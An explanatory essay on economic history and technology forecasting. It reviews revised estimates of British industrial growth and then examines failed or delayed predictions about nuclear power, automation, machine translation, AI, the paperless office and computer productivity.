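Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first full set of British national income estimates in 1962. In *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History*, a review of their book, Harley notes that they found investment rising gradually from 1770 to 1840. If there was any sudden jump, it came with the railways.

Deane and Cole's output figures fit Rostow's account better, showing growth turning sharply upwards in the 1780s and 1790s, as he had claimed. But they had no direct measure of output for most of the eighteenth-century economy. They mostly used population to estimate farming and services, which together made up nearly three-quarters of the index, and the volume of foreign trade to estimate the industries that exported. The trade boom of the 1780s and 1790s therefore raised the index regardless of how much industry actually produced. Harley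 also found a contradiction in their book. Its study of textiles, the most dynamic industry, showed output growing by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while its index for all manufacturing more than doubled.

In a 1982 article, Knick Harley recalculated the industrial figures and examined an older index by the German economist Walther Hoffmann, which put the start of rapid growth at about 1770. Hoffmann had no data for many industries and assumed they had grown at the average rate of those he could measure. The measured industries included cotton, whose output grew by 2,200% between 1770 and 1815, and iron, which grew by 350%. Most others grew by 40% to 200%. Hoffmann's method in effect doubled the weights of cotton and iron from 6% each to 12%.

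A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. It converts each industry's growth into a yearly rate and multiplies that rate by the industry's weight. The rates for cotton and iron follow from Harley's figures, while the rate for everything else is assumed to equal 60% growth over the 45 years.

| | Growth a year | Contribution at correct weights | Contribution at doubled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
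| Cotton | 7.0% | 0.42 (weight 6%) | 0.84 (weight 12%) |
| Iron | 3.3% | 0.20 (weight 6%) | 0.40 (weight 12%) |
| Everything else | 1.04% | 0.92 (weight 88%) | 0.79 (weight 76%) |
| **All industry** | | **1.5% a year** | **2.0% a year** |

Industrial output doubles between 1770 and 1815 if it grows at 1.5% a year, and reaches two and a half times its 1770 level at 2.0%. The whole difference comes from treating brewers, tanners and wool weavers as if they had been partly mechanised. Harley estimated that cotton, iron and steam together made up less than a quarter of British manufacturing even in the 1840s.

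In 1982, Harley estimated that British industrial output grew by 1.5 to 1.7% a year between 1770 and 1815, and by about 3% a year from then until 1841. This was about a third slower than Deane and Cole had thought. He also estimated that income per head grew by only about 0.33% a year up to 1815. In a 1985 book, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts put industrial growth in the earlier period at 2.15% a year. He lowered that to 1.4% in a 1989 paper with two colleagues, and in 1992 he and Harley settled on 1.5%.

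### Could the new figures be too low?

The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson attacked this revision in their 1992 article *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*. Crafts had assumed that services grew no faster than industry, although transport, finance and the law were plainly changing. He and Harley had also left out pottery, glass, chemicals and other trades that saw innovation, and they had no way to count improvements in quality or small firms that kept no records. Berg and Hudson argued that nearly all of these errors made growth look slower than it was, so they would not cancel out.

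Berg and Hudson also objected sharply to the method. Crafts had looked for a lasting rise in the growth of industrial output in seven European countries and found one only in Britain and Hungary, although Germany and Russia had obviously industrialised too. Berg and Hudson wrote that either the figures were badly wrong or a change in the national growth rate was a poor sign of economic transformation. They preferred to look at the work of women and children, regional specialisation and population growth.

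In 1997 Peter Temin, an American economic historian, used Britain's exports to argue that many industries had advanced. If only cotton and iron had become more efficient, he reasoned, Britain should have exported those two and imported most other manufactures, but it also exported pottery, silverware, soap and stationery. Crafts and Harley answered with a model of the British economy and its trade. Because the population was growing fast and farmland was limited, Britain needed to import food, and it had to pay with whatever manufactures it could sell. In their model, Britain could export a wide range of goods even if only a few industries had progressed rapidly.

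The reply shows that Temin's evidence does not settle the matter, although it does not prove that the other industries stood still. Evidence from incomes is harder for the critics to explain away. Total factor productivity growth equals the amount available to raise wages, profits and rents. An economist can therefore estimate it from what people were paid, without counting the output of each industry. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, did the calculation both ways. For 1800–30 the output method gave 0.38% a year. The income method used the yearly growth of real wages, profit rates and land rents, each multiplied by its approximate share of national income:

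(0.6 × 0.59) + (0.25 × −0.21) + (0.15 × 1.60) = 0.54% a year.

The second figure is higher, as Berg and Hudson might have expected, but still small. Both methods rely on the same estimates of the general price level, so they are not fully independent.

### Where the figures stand

Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published new yearly estimates of British output in 2015. They raised some of the earlier growth rates a little but did not bring back the take-off. Crafts used their data for these growth rates:

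| Period | Total output | Output per worker | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 1.2% a year | 0.43% | 0.32% |
| 1800–30 | 1.6% | 0.31% | 0.38% |
| 1830–60 | 2.3% | 0.92% | 0.64% |

Deane and Cole had estimated that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, or 47% in total. The revised rate implies a rise of about 10%.

Output per worker in Britain hardly changed in the 1780s but rose by about 9% between 1790 and 1800, within Rostow's two decades. It was only 2% higher in 1820 than in 1800, which is hard to reconcile with growth that had become automatic. The next strong decade was the 1830s, when it rose by 15%. If British productivity has a turning point in this period, it comes around 1830, nearly half a century after Rostow's date.

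Famous inventions made so little difference at first partly because few people worked in the industries they changed most. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of British workers. Farming and most services had changed much less, and steam added almost nothing to national productivity growth before 1830. The economic historian Joel Mokyr concluded in 1999 that an economy cannot speed up very suddenly if its structure is changing as it grows. The fastest-growing industries, like the early railways, were at first too small a part of the economy to raise national growth by much.

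The industrial revolution was still important. Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, about three times as fast as in the previous seventy years. Crafts estimated that in earlier centuries the additional people would have pushed real wages down by about a quarter. Instead, workers' real earnings rose by 12%. That gain was disappointing for fifty years of invention, but no earlier British economy could have achieved it with its population growing that fast. Historians had once seen the period as a dramatic take-off, but in a 2021 survey Crafts described it as a gradual acceleration that eventually led to lasting improvements in living standards.

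Rostow was not persuaded. His memoir still had Britain taking off in the 1780s, followed by other countries in groups, like school classes graduating.

### Take-off in the shops

Development economists kept the word "takeoff" but used it to claim less. Mark Spiegel, of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, and a co-author use it for a country's move from stagnation to faster growth, and treat the causes as a question for research.

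Marketing researchers gave "take-off" an even narrower meaning, the point at which sales of a new product suddenly begin to climb after a slow start. In *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied 31 successful types of household durable goods sold in the United States. They defined take-off as the first year in which sales growth crossed a threshold, which they set higher for products with very small sales because a few extra buyers can double the total. Products launched after the Second World War took an average of six years to take off. At that point, market penetration, the share of potential buyers who had bought the product, was only about 1.7%.

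This kind of take-off is much easier to verify than Rostow's, because the researchers fixed a rule and applied it to sales records. It also happens much earlier, when a product has reached almost none of its eventual buyers and any effect on the wider economy is even further away. Golder and Tellis studied only products that had succeeded, so their six-year average can't be used to estimate the chance that a product still selling slowly will take off.

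## Nuclear power, automation and machine translation, 1945 to 1975

Between 1954 and 1965, while Rostow was describing past take-offs, American officials and scientists predicted electricity that would cost almost nothing, an economy that would need few workers, automatic translation, and machines able to do any work a person could.

A forecast of this kind can fail in at least three ways. If only the date is wrong, the technology does what the forecaster promised, but later. If the cost is wrong, the technology works but is too expensive to spread as expected unless its cost falls. If the mechanism is wrong, the technology does not lead to the predicted result in the way the forecaster supposed, and the result may come about by another route or not at all.

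### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told an audience of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected those children to live far longer and to know of great famines only from history. He said a serious government body should not make predictions, but that he felt free to do so as a private person.

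Strauss did not name the source of this electricity. Some defenders of nuclear power believe he meant fusion, which joins light atoms, rather than fission, which splits heavy atoms and powers every commercial reactor. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, made the fullest case for this view in 1980. It pointed out that Strauss championed Project Sherwood, a secret fusion programme that he could not mention in public.

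Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), examined whether Strauss meant fission or fusion in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. The evidence strongly favours fission. The speech dealt with fission, and Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest that fusion was the hidden subject. Days after the speech, radio interviewers asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He replied that unmetered power might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it. When he did discuss fusion publicly, in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. Wellock also concluded that Strauss was speaking for himself and not for the industry.

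Power companies disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. That objection held up well. Construction typically accounts for 60 to 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (1994). Even with free uranium, customers would have had to pay for the reactor, its staff and the wires to their homes.

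### A thousand reactors by 2000

The AEC's official forecasts influenced investment more than Strauss's remark did. They give capacity in gigawatts (GW), and a typical large reactor produces slightly more than one. The AEC repeatedly raised its projections in the 1960s, as Resources for the Future's *Atomic power plants* noted at the time. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over the AEC's research, began to cut them in 1975.

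| Forecast made | For the year | Forecast capacity | Actual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 1980 | 120–170 GW | about 52 GW |
| 1972 | 2000 | 825–1,500 GW | 98 GW |
| 1974, lowest case | 1985 | 230 GW | about 79 GW |
| 1974, lowest case | 2000 | 850 GW | 98 GW |
| 1975, lowest case | 2000 | 625 GW | 98 GW |

The two lowest-case forecasts of nuclear capacity for 2000 come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and even the reduced one was more than six times too high. Another forecast was for 1,200 GW by 2000, with almost 700 GW of that added in the 1990s. American nuclear capacity fell slightly in that decade, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

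Forecasters had some grounds for optimism. An experimental reactor first produced electricity in 1951, and the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania reached full power in 1957. Westinghouse and General Electric then offered to build plants at fixed prices and took large losses on them. The order for the Oyster Creek plant in 1963 set off a rush, and utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. But according to Resources for the Future's *Nuclear reactions*, the utilities were relying on calculations that nuclear power would be competitive, which no plant had yet demonstrated.

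Lane (1977), in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, reviewed more than twenty energy forecasts and found that most extrapolated past growth, usually as an exponential. To forecast nuclear capacity, analysts first projected electricity demand and converted it into the generating capacity needed. They then subtracted existing capacity and assumed what share of the new capacity would be nuclear. Any error in projected demand growth therefore changed the forecast number of reactors.

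### Why utilities stopped ordering

American utilities had 109 working reactors in 1993, which supplied 21% of the country's electricity. The industry was large, but a fraction of the size the AEC had expected. In *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, part of a 1984 study of nuclear power, the US Office of Technology Assessment counted more than 100 reactors that utilities had cancelled since 1972. Those reactors made up about 110 of the 246 GW ever ordered. Utilities ordered no reactors after 1978 and never finished any they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

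Slower growth in demand was the first cause. Electricity use grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, but only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. If demand had kept growing at 7.1% from 1972 to 2000, it would have reached 6.8 times its starting level, and utilities would have had to add 5.8 times their 1972 capacity. At 2.6%, demand would have roughly doubled, and they would have had to add only about 1.1 times their 1972 capacity. By this rough calculation, which ignores the replacement of old plants, the slowdown alone would have removed more than four-fifths of the market for new power stations of every kind.

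The oil crisis of 1973–74 caused part of the slowdown by raising energy prices and encouraging people to save energy. Many forecasters had expected the crisis to help nuclear power. In *Comparative Evaluation of Solar, Fission, Fusion, and Fossil Energy Resources*, Clement (1974) thought it would dramatically speed up nuclear power's growth and cited an estimate that nuclear plants would match or overtake fossil fuels by 2000.

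Cost, rather than demand, explains why utilities cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units. Nuclear plants due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971, after adjusting for inflation, while the cost of coal plants roughly tripled. Gielecki and Hewlett report a study of 75 reactors that compared the builders' first estimates with the final costs. The figures below are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity and exclude interest.

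| Construction began | First estimate | Final cost | Final cost ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 2.1 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1976–77 | $794 | $2,132 | 2.7 |

Utilities learned to raise their estimates, but costs rose faster. Final costs exceeded even the estimates made when plants were 90% complete, by about 14% on average. Manufacturers had moved to very large reactors before they had much experience with small ones. The savings they expected from size did not appear, because large plants took so much longer to build. Most American reactors were also custom designs, so builders could apply few lessons from one to the next.

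Regulation added to the cost, especially after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. New safety rules required builders to change designs and operators to hire many more people. The average plant had 150 employees in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990. But the decline had begun before the accident. Utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine by the end of September 1974 (Davis 2019, *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*), and they cancelled 40 orders in the four years before the accident (*Atomic energy 1945 1985*, The Wilson Quarterly).

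France is the main evidence that physics did not fix the costs. Its state-owned utility built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs from the 1970s, and the country came to get about three-quarters of its electricity from them. The AEC's engineers were right that reactors would work, but its forecasters were wrong about what American utilities would pay for them and how much electricity Americans would use. Neither forecast came true in the following decades, and the United States still had only about 100 GW of nuclear capacity in the early 2020s.

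### The end of jobs, 1964

In March 1964 a group calling itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on weapons, human rights and "cybernation", meaning the combination of computers with automatic, self-regulating machines. Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The committee wrote that cybernation gave the economy "almost unlimited productive capacity" while needing less and less human labour. Because most people got their share of what the economy produced through wages, the committee argued that the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

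The committee offered several kinds of evidence:

- **Productivity:** output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the post-war average.
- **Unemployment:** the official rate had stayed at or above 5.5% in the 1960s. The committee put the true number of people who wanted work at over 8 million, twice the official figure.
- **New jobs:** of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had provided only about 200,000 "through its own efforts".

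From this the committee concluded that machines were improving faster than many people could keep up with, and that a permanent jobless class was forming. It predicted that if cybernation spread through services as many experts expected, private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years. The committee declined to say how fast this would happen, but "coming years" is specific enough for the prediction to be checked.

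Johnson had already proposed a commission on automation in his *Letter to the President of the Senate* of 9 March 1964, two weeks before the memorandum. By then the press and public were in what the historian Andrew Meade McGee calls an "automation panic" in *Confronting Automation*. Congress approved the commission that August. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that its task was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr., who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers.

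The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. It accepted part of the committee's evidence. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 3% a year since 1947, compared with 2% in the previous 35 years. The labour force was about to grow by 1.9% a year. If working hours stay the same, those two rates show how fast output must grow to keep unemployment from rising:

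1.03 × 1.019 = 1.05, or about 5% a year.

When output grows more slowly than this, unemployment rises, with or without new machines. The commission blamed persistent unemployment mainly on slow growth in demand, which the government could speed up. Technology strongly influenced which workers lost their jobs. The memorandum had considered this argument and rejected it on the grounds that demand could not grow fast enough.

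After tax cuts in early 1964, the American economy grew by about 6% a year for three years. Unemployment had fallen to 3.8% when the commission reported, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014), and it averaged 3.5% in 1969. Private employers added about nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969. Total employment rose from 69 million in 1964 to about 86 million in 1975, despite a deep recession that year.

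The Vietnam War makes this an imperfect test, because military spending raised demand and the draft took young men out of the labour market. The committee had argued that military and space budgets were already hiding the true level of unemployment. But employment kept growing long after the war ended, and by 2000 it was about twice its 1964 level.

The committee's claims about particular workers were better supported. The number of coal miners had fallen by 46% in seven years after 1947, and factories had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs in 1966 than at the end of the Korean War. Machines had also displaced many Black farm workers, who moved to cities where factories were cutting the less skilled jobs open to them. The Black unemployment rate remained about twice the white rate for decades.

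The central prediction failed because the committee wrongly reasoned that if each product took less labour, the economy would need fewer workers. That follows only if people do not buy more products, or new kinds of products and services, as they grow richer. The committee also expected automation to accelerate, but growth in output per hour slowed sharply after 1973.

### Sixty sentences of Russian

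On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM gave reporters in New York the first public demonstration of machine translation. An operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Roman letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed each one in English within seconds. One translation was "We transmit thoughts by means of speech".

The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules. The rules let it reorder words, choose between two English meanings by checking a neighbouring word, and add or leave out a word. To translate the Russian for "major general", for example, it had to reverse the two words. The team prepared more than 60 sentences, many of them about chemistry, and chose the vocabulary and rules to fit them. The sentences contained no questions or negatives, and no word had more than two possible translations.

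Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist who led the project, said machines might be translating texts on important subjects in several languages within five years, perhaps three. He assumed that the demonstration system could become a working translator with a larger dictionary and more rules. The US government found this plausible enough to spend about $20 million on research over the next decade, mainly to translate Soviet scientific work.

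In 1964 the agencies funding the work set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to assess the results. In November 1966 it reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. ALPAC saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation and pointed out that the government had no shortage of human translators. It recommended research on linguistics and on tools to help translators. American funding for machine translation then almost disappeared for about ten years.

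The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had explained the main difficulty in 1960. In the sentence "The box was in the pen", a reader knows that "pen" means a child's playpen because boxes do not fit inside writing pens. No dictionary or rule of grammar supplies that fact, and a translator needs an enormous number of such facts. A larger vocabulary also made the problem harder, because it included more words with several meanings. The demonstration had used sentences that avoided this difficulty, so its success was little evidence that machines could translate ordinary text.

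When Dostert's prediction came true depends on what counts as useful. Scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and at a European research centre in Italy used rough translations from Georgetown's later system in the 1960s and 1970s, because getting a poor translation quickly could be more useful to them than waiting weeks for a good one. The US Air Force adopted a system called Systran in 1970. From 1977 a Canadian system, METEO, translated weather forecasts from English into French, a task with a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences. These successes came roughly 5 to 20 years after Dostert's deadline of 1959, and they suggest that ALPAC's forecast was too pessimistic.

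Machine translation of almost any text became available to the general public only in 2006, when Google launched its free service, and the results became much more fluent after 2016. By that standard, Dostert was nearly half a century early. He was also wrong about the method. Google's system learned from huge collections of texts that people had already translated, instead of using a hand-written dictionary and rules like Georgetown's. Later versions used neural networks, programs that adjust millions of internal numbers to fit examples. Nobody in 1954 had the texts in digital form or the computing power to use them.

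### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made their best-known predictions in a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them, by then.

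Without giving a date, they also predicted that in a "visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". In 1965, the year the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion, Simon did set a deadline, writing in *The Shape of Automation* that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man could do.

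| Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | 1967 | True in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match |
| Important new theorem | 1967 | Arguably true in 1996, clearly true by 2026 |
| Music of aesthetic value | 1967 | Arguably true in the 1990s, with no agreed date |
| Psychology as computer programs | 1967 | Not true of most theories |
| Any work a man can do | 1985 | Not true, though AI can do much skilled desk work |

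The prediction about a theorem is the hardest to score. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but few mathematicians would have called it important, and a person had posed it. By 2026 AI systems were proving major theorems, which clearly met the requirement of importance. The best-known of these results still answered questions that people had posed, so they might not satisfy a strict reading of "discover".

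The composer David Cope wrote a program whose imitation of Bach fooled a concert audience in 1997, but that does not show that its music had won critics' respect. Psychologists widely use computer models of memory, vision and decisions, but they still state most of their theories in words or statistics.

When they made the prediction, Simon and Newell had already written Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. They had also begun a chess program. One chess expert, whose recollection appears on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, had read about that program but knew too much about chess to believe the prediction, and laughed at it. In 1968 the best chess programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks AI predictions.

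The difficulty of chess grows far faster than a small demonstration suggests. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks three moves ahead for each side without shortcuts must examine 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. At 100 positions a second, that takes seven months. Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million a second, would need nine seconds.

Simon and Newell had hoped to avoid such searches by using heuristics, rules of thumb like those people use. Deep Blue had some chess knowledge but won largely through the speed of its specially designed chips. The systems that proved major theorems in 2026 had learned from very large amounts of text and from practice on problems. The chess and theorem predictions came true 30 to 60 years late, through methods Simon and Newell did not expect. Even if a critic had shown in 1967 that heuristics were not enough, it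 would have been wrong to infer that computers would never succeed.

Conversable Economist revisited the speech in 2020, in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, and judged the world "still some distance from the future" that Simon and Newell had predicted. Machines have since come much closer to that future in mental work. They remain far from it in physical work, where none can do the whole job of a plumber or a nurse. The phrase "any work a man can do" covers both kinds of work.

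Simon did not think that such machines would put everyone out of work. He expected the economy to keep people employed at rising wages, each doing the work in which machines had the smallest advantage. He disagreed with the Triple Revolution memorandum about how the machines would affect employment, though he expected them to be at least as capable as the memorandum predicted. Employment since 1964 supports his argument for machines that can do some of the work, but nobody has yet been able to test it for machines that can do all of it.

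## The paperless office and the computer productivity paradox, 1970 to 2005

In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists, journalists and equipment makers predicted a "computer revolution" in much the same terms that earlier writers had used for steam and electricity. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos told American television viewers in August 1983 that computers would probably affect them "more so than the Industrial Revolution". Computers spread through offices about as quickly as the bolder forecasters expected, but their effects on paper use and productivity were much harder to predict.

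### The computer revolution and its first critics

In *The Mythos of the Electronic Revolution* (1970), the communication scholar James Carey and his co-author John Quirk argued that Americans had attached the same hopes to one technology after another. A version of the essay in Carey's later book, *Communication as Culture*, gives the history. Before the Civil War, a speaker in South Carolina praised steam for its power to "subdue prejudice" and unite the country. After the war, when industry had brought slums and class conflict, many writers transferred their hopes from steam to electricity. The economist Henry Charles Carey compared a harmonious society to "a great electric battery". But electricity, and later electronics, had mostly concentrated power in large utilities, corporations, broadcasting networks and the military.

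In *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1984) defined "mythinformation" as an "almost religious conviction" that computers and easy access to electronic information would automatically make a better world. He found four assumptions behind it: people are short of information, information is knowledge, knowledge is power, and wider access to information therefore makes power more equal.

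Winner disputed each of them. The US Army was rejecting recruits who could not read its manuals, and more information would not have helped them. He argued that knowing about a problem does not give anyone the power to fix it. Americans had also voted less as television brought them more political news, so he doubted that home computers would revive democracy.

Winner himself predicted that computers would strengthen large companies and government agencies, and that most new jobs would be poorly paid service work. The jobs prediction was about half right. Over the following decades, American employment grew in both well-paid professional work and poorly paid cleaning, catering and care work, while mid-paid clerical and factory employment shrank.

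These critics showed that enthusiasm was a poor guide to how a technology would change society, but the change could still be large. People had also made extravagant claims for electricity before it transformed factories.

### The paperless office

In June 1975 the magazine Business Week asked people in the industry about the office of the future. Afflictor's *Will The Office Change All That Much?* reprints their answers, which disagreed sharply:

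- **George Pake**, head of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, saw "absolutely no question" of a revolution within 20 years. In 1995 he would have a screen and keyboard on his desk and use them to call up files and receive mail. He did not know how much printed paper he would want.
- **Vincent Giuliano**, of the consultancy Arthur D. Little, expected business use of paper for records and correspondence to be declining by 1980, and most record-handling to be electronic by 1990.
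- **Evelyn Berezin**, whose company made text-editing typewriters, thought it would all take a long time. The computer industry of the 1950s, she said, had expected the whole world to have changed over by 1960.

Business Insider's *40 Years Ago, This Is What People Thought The Office Of The Future Would Look Like* quotes the head of another equipment company as saying that IBM and Xerox would "dictate the future". Neither company did so for long. Xerox's researchers built much of what Pake described, but other companies made most of the money from it. IBM soon lost control of the personal computer standard it had set in 1981.

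Pake's forecast of the equipment was excellent. By 1995 screens, keyboards and e-mail were ordinary in American offices. Giuliano's forecast about paper was wrong for at least two decades. In *Nondurable Goods*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates how much copier paper, computer printout and stationery Americans threw away or recycled. The per-person figures below are those totals divided by the population.

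| Year | Office-type paper discarded (million US tons) | Pounds per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.65 | 26 |
| 1980 | 4.00 | 35 |
| 1990 | 6.41 | 52 |
| 2000 | 7.42 | 53 |
| 2010 | 5.26 | 34 |
| 2018 | 3.97 | 24 |

The series includes paper from homes and schools, so it is only a rough guide to offices. But it agrees with what people in the business saw at the time. In *The paperless office*, Calvert (1987), an official of a British trade association for office equipment, reported that offices were using more paper than ever.

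In *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2002), Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper reported that organisations used an average of 40% more paper once they had e-mail. They explained this through the "affordances" of paper, meaning the things its physical properties let people do. A reader can spread several sheets across a desk, flick between them, scribble in a margin and hand one to a colleague. The screens of the 1990s made all of this difficult. E-mail and the web gave people far more documents to read, and cheap desktop printers let them read those documents on paper, as they preferred.

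Computers made documents cheaper to produce and send, which for about 20 years increased demand for paper by more than screens reduced it. Forecasters had assumed screens would replace paper because both can display a document.

Organisations that simply removed paper often ran into trouble. *Our ongoing love affair with paper*, Grossman's review of Sellen and Harper's book, describes police forces whose new database did not suit the way officers talked to the public while filling in a form. The forces found the database unusable, although going back to paper forms doubled their workload. Sellen and Harper concluded that cutting paper worked only as part of redesigning the work.

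Paper use eventually fell. Conversable Economist's *The paperless office headed that way at last* (2012) quotes an environmental group's finding that North America used 24% less paper of all kinds, including packaging, in 2009 than in 2006. The group mainly credited the financial crisis, which made companies examine what they were printing. But the EPA's figure for office paper had already fallen by 11% between 2000 and 2005, so the crisis cannot be the whole explanation. Paper use also did not recover with the economy. American shipments of printing and writing paper fell by another 8% in 2025, according to PaperAge's *Total U.S. Printing-Writing Paper Shipments Decreased 11% in December 2025* (2026).

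By 2018 Americans were discarding slightly less office paper per person than in 1970. The decline Giuliano predicted therefore happened, but it began more than 20 years late. An office with no paper is still unusual.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense microchips. The new machines would draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge, rather than mainly do arithmetic, and would divide the work among many processors. The planners wanted a machine that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second. They hoped it would lead to computers that understood speech, translated between languages and gave expert advice.

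The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck publicised the project in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They warned that Japan might dominate computing, and wrote that the wealth of nations would depend on "information, knowledge and intelligence". The prospect alarmed other governments. In response, the American military began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years, and Britain set up the £350 million Alvey programme.

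The Japanese government spent about ¥54 billion, or more than $400 million, on the project. By 1992 it had built several working parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and had roughly reached the low end of its target speed range. It had also trained many researchers and produced respected work on logic programming. It had not produced computers that could converse or translate as its planners had hoped, and industry had little use for the machines. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

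The planners had made two wrong assumptions. They expected specialised hardware to keep an advantage, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that they could run the same kind of program nearly as well and much more cheaply. They also treated inference speed as the main obstacle, but somebody still had to write down the facts a fast logic machine would reason from, a difficulty Bar-Hillel had pointed out in machine translation in 1960.

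### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow, who had questioned Rostow at Konstanz and sat on the automation commission, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth had slowed sharply after 1973, just as companies were buying computers in large numbers. Economists suggested four main explanations.

One possible explanation is **bad measurement**, meaning that the statistics miss the benefits of computers. A bank's customers gain from a cash machine they can use at night, but that gain is hard to count as extra output in national accounts. The statistics could also miss improvements in the computers themselves. If a $2,000 computer is twice as fast as last year's $2,000 model, the buyer gets more for the same money. Statisticians handle this with hedonic prices, which adjust a product's price for features such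 as speed and memory.

American statisticians already used hedonic prices for computers, while British ones did not. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, used this difference to estimate how much the method mattered. Between 1979 and 1989, American figures showed computer prices falling by 7.3 percentage points a year more than British figures did. The adjustment raised the estimated contribution of computers to American growth by a little less than 0.2 points a year. This effect was modest, and American figures already included it when Solow complained. Errors in measuring services were probably larger, but they would explain a slowdown only if they had worsened after 1973, and economists found limited evidence for that.

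**Too little capital.** Computers were easy to see but made up a small part of the equipment in use. Computing equipment provided no more than about 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990, according to figures that David and Wright took from Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh. As with Britain's early railways, even very fast investment could add little to national growth while the share was small. This explanation fits the evidence for the 1980s well, and it correctly implied that computers would contribute more as their share rose.

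A firm can use computers to take customers from its rivals without increasing the industry's total sales. If two shops buy computers to target their advertisements better, each may win some of the other's customers, and together they sell no more than before. Each still had good reason to buy, since it would have lost customers otherwise. If most business computing were like this, studies of firms would find large benefits and studies of whole industries would find none. Consistent with this, Stiroh found no clear effect of computer investment on total factor productivity (TFP) across industries between 1974 and 1991. In the late 1990s, though, industries that used computers heavily accounted for much of the improvement in labour productivity, which competition for customers within an industry cannot explain.

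One possible explanation for the paradox is that firms needed years to reorganise before computers paid off. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested this using data from 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. When they compared changes over a single year, computers raised output by about as much as their cost would suggest. Over periods of five to seven years, the benefit was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt argued that the extra benefit came from new skills and ways of working that firms had added in the meantime. However, well-run firms may have invested more steadily in computers, which would exaggerate the effect.

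### The dynamo and the computer

The best-known version of the argument from delay is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. He suggested that an observer in 1900 could have made Solow's complaint about the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Electric lighting and power stations were already familiar, but the surge in factory productivity was still two decades away. Likewise, businesses that added computers to an organisation designed for paper might have to reorganise before they gained much.

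David and Wright calculated that by the late 1980s the American economy had computerised about as far as its factories had electrified at the start of the twentieth century. The use of motors attached to individual machines also grew from 1899 to 1914 at almost exactly the same rate as computers' share of equipment services did later.

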